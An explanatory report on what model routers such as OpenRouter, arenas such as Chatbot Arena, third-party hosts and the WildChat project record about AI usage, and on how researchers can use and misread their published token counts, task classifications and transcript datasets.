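# Model routers, arenas and third-party hosts as sources of AI usage data

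## What routers, arenas and hosts can see

Most people who use an AI model do so through a service owned by the company that trained the model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. That company is the model's *developer*, and its own widely used service is a *mainstream product*. People can also reach a model through an *intermediary*, a service that passes requests to other companies' models or runs those models itself. A developer's records mainly cover its own models, but an intermediary's can cover models from dozens of developers, so they may be useful for studying, for instance, where people go after a model refuses a request.

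A *router* gives its customers access to many models through one account and forwards each request to a company that runs the model. OpenRouter, founded in 2023, is the largest. A *host* runs models on its own computers and sells access to them. Hosts include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as well as smaller companies such as Together AI and DeepInfra, which mostly run *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Many hosts can offer the same open-weight model because nobody needs the developer's permission to run it. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 27 hosts in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 of them competing to serve some models. An *arena* is a public site that sends a user's prompt to two unnamed models and asks the user to vote for the better answer. Chatbot Arena, now called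 Arena, is the best known.

Companies count and bill model use in *tokens*, units of text that are often part of a word. Models split text differently, so token counts from different models are only roughly comparable. *Metadata* is the record of a request without its text, including the time, the model, the token counts and whether the model called a tool. A *transcript* is the text of the conversation. The difference matters a great deal for safety questions, because metadata can show that one app sent a model 40,000 requests on a Tuesday but not whether any of them concerned nerve agents.

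### One request, from a phone to a model and back

Suppose a student types a chemistry question into a homework app. The app's maker has no model of its own, so it built the app to send questions through OpenRouter to an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The app maker knows the most about the user. It has their account, probably their email address and payment details, and everything they have typed. Before sending a question on, the app usually adds instructions and the earlier part of the conversation, so the user didn't write all of the text it sends.

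The app maker largely decides how much OpenRouter learns about the source of the request. The request has to carry the key to the app maker's account, so OpenRouter always knows which customer to charge. The rest is optional. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* describes a field where an app can put a stable code for each user. OpenRouter's *App Attribution* describes labels for the app's web address, its name and a category from a fixed list (roleplay, creative writing, several kinds of coding tool). An app that leaves out the address does not appear in OpenRouter's public rankings. OpenRouter therefore sees the student as a code at most, and if the app sends no codes, OpenRouter cannot distinguish her from the app's other users.

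Her question passes through OpenRouter's systems in full, but mostly does not stay there. OpenRouter stores metadata for every request. It keeps text only in certain cases:

- The customer has switched on logging for its own use, for example to find bugs.
- The customer has agreed to let OpenRouter use the text to improve its product, in return for a 1% discount.
- Automatic screening has flagged possible child sexual abuse material.
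- The request goes to a host on "safety retention" terms, under which OpenRouter or the host may keep any prompt and answer, solely to prevent abuse.

(OpenRouter also sorts a small sample of prompts by subject to produce its figures on what people use models for.) The app maker is the customer and makes these choices. The student has no part in them and would not normally know that OpenRouter exists. OpenRouter does not let customers delete their activity logs, which hold the metadata.

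AI Gateway, a comparable service from the network company Cloudflare, keeps more than this by default. According to Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026), it stores the text of requests and answers along with the metadata, and a customer who wants only the metadata has to add an instruction to the request. Whether a router has transcripts therefore depends on the company's defaults and on how many customers change them.

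OpenRouter next picks a host, the company whose computers will run the model. In the student's case, the app maker has already chosen the model. OpenRouter bases its choice of host on the customer's preferences, price, speed, whether the host is up, and whether the host still holds an earlier part of the same prompt in temporary storage. It changes this rule from time to time. In a recent issue of its data newsletter, OpenRouter announced that it had stopped sending traffic mostly to the cheapest host and now weighs speed and reliability for every request, which it called its biggest change to this step so far. Such a change can gain or lose a host a good deal of traffic even if customers change nothing.

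An app can also request "auto" instead of a named model, and software then analyzes the prompt and picks one. OpenRouter's *Auto Router* lists prompt complexity, task type and model capabilities among the factors, and credits the technology to another company, NotDiamond. The response includes the name of the model that produced it, so the record is complete. The app's user doesn't choose the model in either case. A rise in a model's traffic reflects app makers' preferences when apps name the model, but it may reflect only a new version of the selection software when the router chooses.

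The host receives the full text, since it cannot run the model without it, but little information about the student. If a host requires some identity for the user, OpenRouter sends a hash (a scrambled code that stays the same across requests but does not reveal the original), never the app's own code for that user. If the app supplied no code, all of its users share one identity, and a host that blocks one abusive user may block the entire app. Safety work is also harder, because a host that sees a run of alarming chemistry questions may be unable to tell whether they came from one persistent person or two hundred students with the same assignment.

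Each host sets its own policy on whether to keep the text. OpenRouter sorts hosts into those that store nothing after processing, those that may store anything to prevent abuse, and those that store text for a stated period, some of which may also train models on it. Customers can refuse hosts that train. Pinstripes, a small host, promises in its *Data Policy* (2026) to keep no lasting log of text, including text that arrives through OpenRouter. If the model runs a web search or code, the company that provides that tool also receives part of the conversation, under a separate policy.

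The answer then travels back through OpenRouter to the app and the phone, and each company along the route can record how many tokens it contained and how long it took. Payments also create records. Any payment from the student goes to the app maker. The app maker has bought credits from OpenRouter in advance, with an added fee of 5.5% in 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. A customer could instead use its own key from a developer such as OpenAI and pay OpenRouter 5% of what the request would have cost. The developer then bills the app maker directly, so it knows who the customer is.

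Users type prompts directly into an arena's own page, with no app in between, so the arena has the prompt, both answers and the vote. It has little reason to identify the user. The developers of the two models see only a request from the arena's account, with no information about the user.

### Why a developer sees only its own models

OpenAI can use its logs to work out how many ChatGPT users asked for help with a phishing email last month and how often the model refused. But the logs don't include requests to other companies' models, so OpenAI can't tell whether a user gave up or took the same request to a competitor.

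Even a model's developer sees only part of how its models are used. Much use comes through the *API*, the channel by which other companies' software sends requests to a model. The developer has the text of these requests but knows the app's users only as codes. In *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, OpenAI asks app makers to hash each username or email address before sending it. Anthropic sells access to Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. The developer of an open-weight model may see nothing at all. When DeepInfra runs a DeepSeek model for the student's homework app, DeepSeek receives no text, metadata or money, and has no way to learn that the request took place.

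OpenRouter can record that an account moved from one developer's model to another's, which no developer can. But the account usually belongs to an app maker, so the move may be one engineer changing a line of code for thousands of users. If one of those users leaves the app for ChatGPT, OpenRouter can't track them there, just as OpenAI can't track its own users after they leave.

Outside researchers have less data than any of these companies. Developers publish studies of use, but Demirer and colleagues point out that most draw only on the developer's own data, which makes it very hard to compare models across developers. These economists instead collected OpenRouter's public web pages, including old copies from the Internet Archive. The pages showed token counts by model and date, and sometimes by app or category of use, but not the text of prompts or responses. The economists checked many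 of their results against totals by firm from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Two of the four work at Microsoft, so other researchers may not be able to make the same check.

Hosts are harder still to study from outside. Nathan Lambert, who maintains a public dashboard on the use of open-weight models, calls all existing measurements of it "incredibly imprecise". In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) writes that the numbers from smaller hosts are largely marketing and that he has not seen Amazon or Microsoft break down use by category of model. OpenRouter shares more than these hosts do. Anyone may reuse its rankings with attribution, according to its *LLM Rankings*, and it also offers machine-readable daily figures for the 50 most used models, but all of this data is aggregated.

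### How much of AI use passes through OpenRouter

A year ago, routers, arenas and hosts could see little of overall AI usage. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenRouter handled just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late November 2025, while OpenAI's API had averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute through its API in October, or about 10 trillion a day. OpenRouter therefore handled roughly a tenth as many tokens as either developer's API.

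That ratio is badly out of date. In August 2026, when it announced its sale to the payments company Stripe, OpenRouter (2026) reported more than 10 trillion tokens a day, over 400 models, and over 10 million software developers and companies as customers. The total for October was 790 trillion, by EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026), which comes to about 25 trillion a day. For the week that ended on November 22, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 210 trillion, or 30 trillion a day. Google's API had meanwhile reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by late October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is about 46 trillion a day. So within a year OpenRouter went from a tenth of Google's API traffic to more than half of it. (The two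 totals overlap somewhat, since OpenRouter forwards some of its requests to Google.)

Token counts make this growth look larger than it is, though. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid tokens rose 44-fold between a week in early January and a week in mid-November 2026, while spending rose only 7.6-fold because the average price per token fell by 83%. Much of the new volume also comes from software running without a person typing. An account can have several keys, and OpenRouter labels each key as human, mixed or "agentic", meaning that programs use it for long tasks with many steps. EconoTimes reports that agentic keys produced 76% of October's tokens, up from 8% a year earlier. Such an agent typically sends its whole working history back to the model at every step, so one afternoon of automated coding can use more tokens than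 a great many conversations about homework.

A developer's apparent importance also depends heavily on whether usage is measured in tokens or spending. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), an outside estimate for November 27, puts OpenAI at about 5% of OpenRouter's tokens but 26% of its customers' spending, and DeepSeek, as a host of its own models, at 17% of the tokens but 4% of the spending. It also shows Tencent's traffic falling 81% in seven days, so one week's shares may not hold the next.

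These totals for OpenRouter and the developers' APIs exclude the mainstream products. The Gemini app alone has more than a billion monthly users, and their prompts don't pass through a router. OpenRouter's 10 million customers have users of their own, but the August announcement doesn't include a count of them, so OpenRouter's share of the people who use AI is unknown. It is probably far smaller than its share of tokens.

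| Intermediary | What it sees | What it usually publishes | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Text in transit; metadata for every request; the customer's account, sometimes the app and a code for the user | Token totals and rankings by model and app; aggregated reports | The person behind the app; requests that go straight to a developer or host |
| Arena | The prompt, both answers and the vote | Rankings of models; some collections of transcripts | What the same person does on other services; use inside apps and by agents |
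| Host | Text and metadata of the requests it runs; the paying account, or at most a hashed identity if a router sent the request | Little beyond overall figures, often for marketing | Requests that go to other hosts; the person behind the app |

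## Using OpenRouter's published data

OpenRouter's best-known publication is *State of AI*, the December 2025 study of 100 trillion tokens. Its two lead authors work at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the other three work at OpenRouter. OpenRouter also releases figures through a weekly newsletter, a monthly report and a *Data API*, which lets a researcher's software download them directly.

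### How a prompt becomes a published figure

Suppose the student with the homework app asked her chemistry question in October 2025. Her request would have left a metadata record that included the host, the delay and whether the app cancelled the request. OpenRouter had billions of these records, and Aubakirova and Midha used them to work out model shares, prices and prompt lengths without having the text of any prompt or answer.

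For the subjects of prompts, which metadata don't show, the study relies on a separate process that covers about one request in 400:

1. OpenRouter draws a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses.
2. A program called GoogleTagClassifier runs up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt through a text-sorting service from Google Cloud.
3. The service returns one or more topics from a fixed tree, such as "/Computers & Electronics/Programming", each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.
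4. Topics that score below 0.5 drop out.
5. The authors map the remaining topics to broader categories, such as programming, roleplay, translation and education. Prompts that fit none of them go into "Others", which the authors leave out of most results.

The sample is easily large enough for the big categories, since 0.25% of a billion requests is 2.5 million, but it is much too small for rare ones. If one request in a million concerned nerve agents, the sample would include two or three, and the topic tree would presumably put them under chemistry. For the big categories, the errors that matter come from whose requests are in the sample and how the process labels those requests, and a larger sample would not reduce either kind of error.

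### Who is in the sample

OpenRouter has described the sampling inconsistently. In the paper version of the study, Aubakirova and Midha write that OpenRouter does not sample every user automatically, and that users opt in to sharing in return for a discount. The web version lacks that paragraph. According to OpenRouter's current privacy documentation, customers get the 1% discount for letting OpenRouter use their data to improve its product. OpenRouter categorizes a small number of prompts whether or not customers opt in, and for those who haven't, it stores the result without linking it to the account. An older copy of the documentation, *Privacy, Logging, and Data Collection*, also described categorizing prompts from people who had not opted in. Demirer and colleagues write instead that apps get the 1% discount for letting OpenRouter use their calls in its rankings.

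The most likely reading of the documentation is that OpenRouter samples everyone, and that opting in only determines whether it may keep the text and link the category to an account. This is an inference, so anyone whose argument depends on it should ask OpenRouter.

It matters whether the category figures cover only customers who opted in to sharing their text, because those customers probably differ from the rest. The 1% discount is worth $500 a month to an app that spends $50,000, and 20 cents to a hobbyist who spends $20. A company that handles medical records or legal files may have promised its clients never to share their text. People who use a model for something they would rather hide also have an obvious reason to decline. If the paper's account is right, the figures therefore describe the customers with the least to keep private, who are a bad group to search for misuse. OpenRouter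 has not published an opt-in rate or a comparison of the two groups.

None of this affects the results on model shares or prompt lengths, which come from the metadata of all requests.

### What the first 1,000 characters contain

A thousand characters of English is about 250 tokens. By late 2025 the average prompt on OpenRouter had more than 6,000 tokens, and coding prompts routinely had more than 20,000, according to Aubakirova and Midha. The classifier therefore works on roughly 4% of an average prompt and 1% of a long coding prompt.

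Which part it gets depends on what OpenRouter treats as the start of the prompt, which the study doesn't specify. The rest of this paragraph is inferred from how apps usually build their requests. A coding agent's request normally opens with the app maker's instructions on how to behave and which tools to use, followed by the project's files and the user's request. A role-play app's request usually opens with a description of the character. In both cases, the app maker's template or a character sheet written weeks earlier fills the first 1,000 characters, and the same text opens every later turn.

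If so, the category mostly describes the app. The student's question counts as education because the homework app begins by telling the model to act as a tutor. A message telling a role-play character, forty turns in, that the user wants to die still counts as roleplay, and a request to a coding agent for a page that steals passwords still counts as programming. These errors don't cancel out over many requests, because the same opening instructions determine the label for every sampled request from an app. If a large app rewrote those instructions, a category's share could shift within a week without any change in what people do.

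A researcher could test this cheaply, since Google's service is open to outsiders. The test would take the opening instructions of a few public coding agents and role-play programs, cut each at 1,000 characters, and record the labels the service returns. SillyTavern would be a good candidate, since a Hacker News commenter spotted it among the apps that used free models on OpenRouter most. It would be especially useful to learn how often a generic opening ("You are a helpful assistant...") scores below 0.5, because prompts below that score are left out of the results and the paper does not report how many there were.

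The labels can mislead even when the classifier works as intended, because they record topics. In the study, 80% of the tokens in the "science" category fall under the topic "Machine Learning & AI". Using the science share as a rough measure of how often people ask about dangerous biology or chemistry would therefore mostly count questions about AI.

### What counts as roleplay

The study's most quoted surprise is that roleplay made up about 52% of all tokens that open-weight models handled. In the paper version, Aubakirova and Midha define roleplay as Google's "Roleplaying Games" topic, everything under "Adult", and some unlisted "creative dialogue" topics under arts and entertainment. The web version makes adult content a separate category, but both versions give the same breakdown of roleplay: nearly 60% games, 15.6% resources for writers and 15.4% adult content. The published figures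 therefore probably use the paper's wider definition.

Whether roleplay makes up "more than half" of open-weight model use on OpenRouter depends on whether erotica and writing aids count as roleplay. If the breakdown for open-weight models is the same as for all models together (the study gives only the latter), excluding adult content lowers the share from 52% to 44%, and counting only the games topic lowers it to about 31%. Roleplay would still be a very large use of these models on OpenRouter.

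The 15.4% isn't a good measure of sexual content either. A sexual story that opens with an elf's character sheet probably counts as a game. Some prompts also receive more than one label, and the paper does not explain how it divides their tokens. The data is even less useful for studying emotional dependence on AI companions, because the category combines companions with dungeon games, fan fiction and pornography, and none of the published topics separates them.

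### Tokens, dates and billing addresses

Most of the study's shares are shares of tokens, but it sometimes describes them as shares of requests. The text puts programming at over half of token volume by late 2025, while the chart's caption calls it a share of all queries. The study reports that programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones, and at that ratio half of the tokens corresponds to only 20–25% of the requests. The request share is usually the better measure of how often people do something.

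Consistent category labels began only in May 2025, and according to the paper, its category results describe the middle of that year. The paper also gives a programming share of 11% for "early 2025", which must come either from May or from older, less consistent labels. Agentic traffic has grown so much since then that the mid-2025 task mix is a poor guide to the present one (a later section compares that mix with mainstream products).

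The study assigns tokens to countries and regions using billing records, because the location attached to a request is often imprecise or hidden. By this measure Singapore ranks second with 9.2% of tokens, behind the United States with 47% and ahead of Germany and China. When the study came out, a commenter on Hacker News wondered whether Singapore's share was Chinese use through a VPN. A VPN may not change a billing address, but a company that pays from Singapore counts as Singaporean wherever its engineers and users live. The data can't distinguish between these explanations or show how many people in a given country use AI.

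The study's figures for Asia need similar care. In the geography chapter, Asia's share of *spending* rises from 13% to 31%, but the discussion gives the same figures for *tokens*. The table in the web version puts Asia at 28.6% of tokens over the whole period. Anyone who cites the rise should cite it as spending.

### What the Data API offers

OpenRouter (2026) added the daily rankings to its Data API in May 2026, so researchers can now download recent figures instead of relying on a study from the previous year. They need an API key from an OpenRouter account. They can make up to 30 requests a minute and 500 a day, which is ample because a single request can cover a year.

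| Dataset | What it contains | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rankings | Tokens per day for each of the 50 most used public models, and one row called "other" for the rest | Up to 366 days at a time, from January 1, 2025 |
| App rankings | Public apps in order of tokens, or of growth over their recent average | The same |
| Task classifications | Each task's share of sampled requests and of tokens, with the leading models for it | The last seven days only |

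Another dataset gives the median session cost for certain agent programs, by model. The license is Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which permits commercial use. It covers only what the Data API returns, so it excludes figures about individual customers.

OpenRouter is fairly open in its documentation about the weaknesses of these data. The first is that each model's provider counts tokens with its own *tokenizer*, the software that splits text into tokens. Claude's tokens are counted with Anthropic's tokenizer, for example, and GPT models' tokens with OpenAI's. The same page might come to 1,000 tokens with one tokenizer and 1,300 with another (the numbers are invented, but a gap of that size is plausible), so a model can look 30% more used without handling any more text. The gap can also vary with the language, and between code and prose. OpenRouter advises treating the "other" row, which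 adds up counts from many tokenizers, only as a rough magnitude.

The simplest way around this is to compare a model with itself over time. To compare two developers, a researcher can run the same sample of text through both tokenizers and rescale the token counts, though the result depends on how well the sample resembles real traffic. Counting requests avoids the problem entirely, but the daily rankings don't include request counts. According to OpenRouter, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured adoption by OpenRouter requests and cited 97.5 million within four weeks.

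Another weakness is that OpenRouter's data exclude private models, private connections and *zero-data-retention* traffic, which goes only to hosts that store nothing after processing. The customers who insist on zero retention presumably include hospitals, banks and law firms, as well as some people who want to hide misuse. OpenRouter doesn't publish how much traffic it excludes. If more customers switch to zero retention, the public totals will fall or grow more slowly, even if those customers use the models as much as before.

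OpenRouter's data also excludes models that people run on their own machines, because those requests never reach OpenRouter. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, cites this gap to challenge the finding in *State of AI* that small models are losing ground, since small models are the ones that fit on a laptop. Aubakirova and Midha make the same caveat themselves and accept that total use of small models may have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell.

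OpenRouter's *Classifications* explains that the task shares are fractions of sampled traffic, excluding unclassified requests. If 30 of 100 sampled requests are for code, 30 are for other known tasks and 40 are unclassified, the published share for code is 50%. If OpenRouter then improves its software so that it recognizes 20 of those 40, none of them code, the share drops to 37.5% even though usage hasn't changed. The tasks (such as code generation, web search and summarization) also differ from the categories in *State of AI*, so researchers can't join the two into a longer series. And since the API returns only the last seven days, a researcher who wants a trend has to save the response every week.

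App rankings leave out apps that have chosen to stay hidden, and they can also reflect very few people. In a small app, one person's heavy use of a model can look like a change in what users prefer. Simon Willison's software for using language models, for example, has a public page of statistics on OpenRouter. In *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*, Willison (2025) noticed that somebody seemed to have put a lot of traffic through one model, Qwen 3 14B, which had 480 million tokens on the chart.

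Finally, OpenRouter may revise its figures. The current day's total rises as traffic arrives, and older totals can change when the data refresh, so two people who cite different numbers for the same day may both have copied them correctly. Each response includes the time OpenRouter produced it.

### One query, from question to citation

Take the question of how much an open-weight model still gets used a year after its release, compared with a recent closed one. This bears on safety because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so any dangerous ability or weak safeguard in it lasts as long as hosts and users keep running it. A suitable pair is GPT-OSS-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The steps would be:

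1. Request the daily rankings for seven complete days, ending yesterday. Days run on UTC time.
2. Save the whole response, including its timestamp. It will have at most 357 rows (51 a day).
3. Find every row for each model. A free version of a model has its own row, so the two need adding together, and a free version outside the top 50 is hidden in "other".
4. Add up each model's tokens and divide by seven. If a model is missing on some day, treat that day as unknown. It may have had plenty of traffic and still have ranked 51st.
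5. Divide one average by the other.

*Yeltsin in the AI Aisle*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz, illustrates the last two steps with real numbers. It gives seven-day averages of 71.3 billion tokens a day for GPT-OSS-120b and 199.6 billion for Claude Opus 4.8, and concludes that the older model has 36% of the newer one's volume.

The division is right, but 36% is too precise for a comparison across two tokenizers. If Anthropic's tokenizer turned the same text into 30% more tokens than OpenAI's, the ratio in terms of text would be about 46%. If it produced 30% fewer, the ratio would be about 25%. "Between a quarter and a half" is a fair summary until someone measures the tokenizers on realistic text. The ratio also doesn't measure how many people use either model, or what they use it for.

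A paper could say, "In the seven days to [date], OpenRouter's public traffic included about 71 billion tokens a day for GPT-OSS-120b and 200 billion for Claude Opus 4.8, as counted by each model's provider." The citation names OpenRouter and its rankings page and gives the time from the response. Anyone who reprints the data should also include the license.

Shares calculated from OpenRouter's published data apply only to public traffic, and they depend on the total used. In February 2026 Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reported that Chinese models had 61% of total token consumption there. But Aigazine's figures for the same claim, 5.3 trillion tokens out of 8.7 trillion, cover only the ten most used models. The share of all traffic could have been quite different. If the remaining models had handled another 4 trillion tokens, with a fifth of those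 going to Chinese models, the true share would have been 48%. Adding the "other" row to the top 50 avoids this mistake by giving the total for all public traffic. The row doesn't show how much of "other" is Chinese, but assuming that none or all of it is gives the lowest and highest possible shares.

### The newsletter and the monthly reports

*Inferred*, OpenRouter's weekly newsletter, covers topics that the Data API does not. One recent edition listed by OpenRouter covers how many models startups and large organizations use, how much of their work goes to their main model and how often they replace it. Another examines why some customers still use Claude Sonnet 4.5, an old model. Both analyses require records of individual customers, which OpenRouter doesn't release. The newsletter may therefore be the only public source on such questions, but readers can't check its figures, and OpenRouter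 chooses which patterns to write about.

The first monthly report, "Tokens rose 37% in October", is for October 2026 and covers volume, the share of open-weight models, prices, agentic traffic, how well developers keep their customers, and the leading hosts.

An outsider can partly check the headline claim of a 37% rise from September to October. October has one more day than September, so if the 37% compares monthly totals, the daily average rose by about 33%. A researcher could also add up the daily rankings for October and compare the result with the 790 trillion tokens that EconoTimes reports for the month. If the rankings add up to much less, the difference is a first estimate of the private and zero-retention traffic that the Data API leaves out. This holds only if OpenRouter included that traffic in the monthly figure, which a researcher could ask it to confirm.

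### Building a dataset from web pages

Before the Data API existed, researchers who wanted a history of OpenRouter's traffic had to assemble one themselves. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) was an early attempt, and the larger study by Demirer and colleagues replaced it. They used software to copy the numbers from live and archived web pages, a method called *scraping*.

The economists collected three kinds of data. The first came from each model's page, which gave prices, speed, the hosts' data retention policies, the number of requests, and tokens over the previous 90 days, with separate token counts for the ten largest hosts. The second came from pages that gave the results of OpenRouter's sampling by category. The third covered what the economists call users, many of which are apps. OpenRouter listed the top 20 users for each model, and any user on one of these lists had a page that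 showed its use of every model.

That last rule produces an odd sample. It includes the complete record of an app that ranks 20th for an obscure model but omits a far bigger app that ranks 21st for several popular models. An app that slips out of every top 20 disappears from the data as if it had left OpenRouter. So the lists are useful for studying how heavy users divide their traffic between models, but they would be misleading about how many users stop using a model.

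The data begin in July 2023 but have gaps until January 2025, and separate token counts for each host start only after April 2025. The economists had to clean up many model names by hand. Some models also appeared under false names before their official release. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, was listed as "Optimus Alpha", and anyone who didn't know that would miss part of its early use. Offering a model for free can raise its traffic enormously, so the economists leave free requests out of some of their analyses, though they warn that this may introduce errors.

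The Data API is now easier and more reliable than scraping for daily totals since January 2025. Scraping is still useful for earlier dates, models outside the top 50, prices, and the division of traffic between hosts. Archived pages also preserve the figures OpenRouter originally published, even if it later restates them.

The two large studies from December 2025 show how much these choices can matter. Aubakirova and Midha found that open-weight models had grown steadily to about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, but Demirer and colleagues found that the share stayed below 30% and had been falling since August. Different treatment of free requests, which often go to open-weight models, and different rules for which models count as open could each explain some of the gap. Neither study contains enough detail to show whether either explanation is right. The daily rankings now cover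 all of 2025, so someone could label the top 50 models as open or closed and calculate the share with and without the free versions, probably in an afternoon.

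## Using transcripts from arenas and free chat sites

Unlike OpenRouter, a few arenas and free chat sites have published whole conversations, several million in all. These conversations cover a tiny part of AI use, and the newest large collections end in July 2025, but researchers can read them line by line.

### What an arena battle records

Suppose the student with the homework app types her chemistry question into Chatbot Arena instead, the site described in Chiang, Zheng and colleagues' *Chatbot Arena* (2024). She accepts terms of use that let the site publish what she writes. Answers from two unnamed models then appear side by side, and she can vote for one, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until she has a preference. After she votes, the site reveals the models' names. It records the prompt, the answers, the vote, the two models, the language and the time.

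For safety research, the paired answers are probably more useful than the vote. Both models get the same question from the same person, who chose neither model, so differences between users can't explain a difference between the two answers.

Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard method for ranking contestants who meet in pairs. Each AI model gets a score, and a model with score *a* beats one with score *b* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Only the gap between the scores matters. It follows that odds multiply along a chain of models, which makes the method easy to check by hand:

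- GPT-4 Turbo beat an older version of GPT-4 in 68% of their battles, which is odds of 68 to 32, or 2.13.
- The older GPT-4 beat Mixtral, an open-weight model, in 59% of theirs, or odds of 1.44.
- The product is 3.06, so GPT-4 Turbo should beat Mixtral in 3.06 / 4.06 of battles, or 75%.

GPT-4 Turbo did win 75% of its 1,192 battles with Mixtral, but the fit isn't always this good. GPT-4 Turbo beat another model, Mistral Medium, in 69% of their battles, and Mistral Medium beat Mixtral in 54% of theirs. From those two results, the same calculation predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would beat Mixtral 72% of the time. The published scores are the ones that best fit the results across all the pairs.

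Chiang and colleagues also asked graduate students to judge a sample of battles and check the facts, spending three to five minutes on each. The site's users agreed with these experts 73–83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79–90% of the time. Most of the gap came from users who made mistakes or missed factual errors, so a high score is weak evidence that a model's answers are accurate. It is almost no evidence that they are safe, because the paper covers only helpfulness. In July 2026 Arena added a leaderboard that also considers factual accuracy.

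### What the arenas have released

LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, first published battles from the site in July 2023. Its post *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) announced 33,000 of them, from April to June. The release is a cleaned part of the roughly 53,000 votes the site had collected by then. According to the copy of the post that Arena still hosts, each record has the text, vote, language, time, safety tags and an anonymized user ID. LMSYS tried to remove every conversation with personal information but deliberately kept many unsafe ones. LMSYS doesn't name a license in the post but tells users to follow each model's terms when they use its answers.

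*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) followed later in 2023, with a million conversations from April to August. They came from three parts of the site: battles, side-by-side chats with two models chosen by the user, and ordinary chats with one model. Each record has a conversation ID, the model's name, the text, the language and safety tags. The list doesn't include votes, times, user IDs or which part of the site the conversation came from. A researcher therefore can't use these fields to follow one person, plot a trend or separate models that users chose from models that the site assigned.

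The million conversations are also unevenly spread across models. Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model from LMSYS, was the site's default and accounts for 490,712 of them. GPT-4 has 7,304 and Claude 2 has 2,241. A problem that affects one conversation in a thousand would turn up about 490 times for Vicuna-13B and twice for Claude 2.

By its second anniversary in 2025, LMArena, as Arena was then called, reported having released more than 1.5 million prompts and 200,000 votes, so it had made smaller releases as well. In July 2025 it added about 140,000 battles from April 17 to July 25. Arena says this dataset includes a session ID for each continuous conversation, the position of each vote within its session, and tags for categories such as math, creative writing and code. It doesn't describe removing personal or unsafe text, so anyone who plans to quote from these conversations should check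 them for names first. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalog entry for the dataset, counts 53 models and gives the license as CC BY 4.0, which also covers OpenRouter's Data API.

The July 2025 release still seems to be Arena's latest large set of ordinary text battles, though readers can check for a newer one on its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of more than 24,000 paired conversations with models that search the web. In the first half of 2026, Arena released the full history of its leaderboards, which covers ten arenas, including coding and search. This history has scores but no prompts, answers or votes, so it can show which models people preferred in a given month but not what they asked.

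Agent transcripts are harder to find. Arena launched an agent leaderboard in June 2026 that draws on millions of interactions with people doing their jobs. It ranks agents by what Arena calls causal tracing, a method that treats an agent as a system of several components, rather than by pairwise votes. A separate academic project, *Computer Agent Arena*, has published its platform, code and data, but the data covers only 2,201 votes on 12 agents.

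In June 2026 Arena reported more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. The public releases contain roughly 0.25% of the conversations and 0.5% of the votes (developers get more, as a later section explains).

### Topics, languages and a new interface

Arena analyzed its July 2025 data and found that slightly more than half of the recent prompts were in English, with the rest in over 100 other languages. In January 2024, the English share was 77%, according to Chiang and colleagues. About a third of the recent prompts counted as "hard". Hard prompts and coding had become more common, while math, creative writing and "instruction following" had become less common.

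The fall in instruction following is mostly an artifact of how prompts are labeled. Arena uses a language model to sort prompts into categories, and it replaced an older Llama model with one from DeepSeek that applies this label more strictly. Anyone who compares categories over time should run one classifier on the whole period rather than rely on the dataset's tags.

Language counts can mislead in the same way. Zheng and colleagues found 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M using automatic detection. In a later comparison, the WildChat researchers found 65 in the same dataset. They used different software and, at least for their own data, ignored any language with 100 prompts or fewer.

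Arena also launched a new interface on May 27, 2025, partway through the period, which lets users ask a follow-up question after they vote. The site draws two new models to answer it and gives both the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. After a tie, each new model gets one of the two earlier answers. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, but one session had 118 votes.

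This matters because a model's second-round answer continues a conversation that another model partly wrote. Arena found that Gemini models win less often in later rounds, and that the drop is smaller when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wins more often in later rounds. The effect on safety could be larger, because a model that would refuse a fresh request for something dangerous may continue an explanation that an earlier model left half finished. That is a guess, but the dataset could be used to test it. Until someone does, the safest way to compare models is to keep only the first vote in each session, as Arena did for its own statistics on the new interface. This also prevents one long session from counting 118 times.

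### WildChat

WildChat was a third-party service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models on two public web pages. Researchers, mainly at Cornell and the Allen Institute for AI, paid for the access. Users didn't need an account, but in return they had to accept an agreement and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish or share their data. WildChat covers only OpenAI's models, so it can't be used to compare OpenAI with other developers.

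In *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues published about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. Unlike LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat records the time, country, state, browser details and a hash of each user's IP address, so a researcher can roughly follow one person from chat to chat. Zhao and colleagues used software to mask names, phone numbers and other personal details in ten languages, and held back 14,743 conversations for a benchmark.

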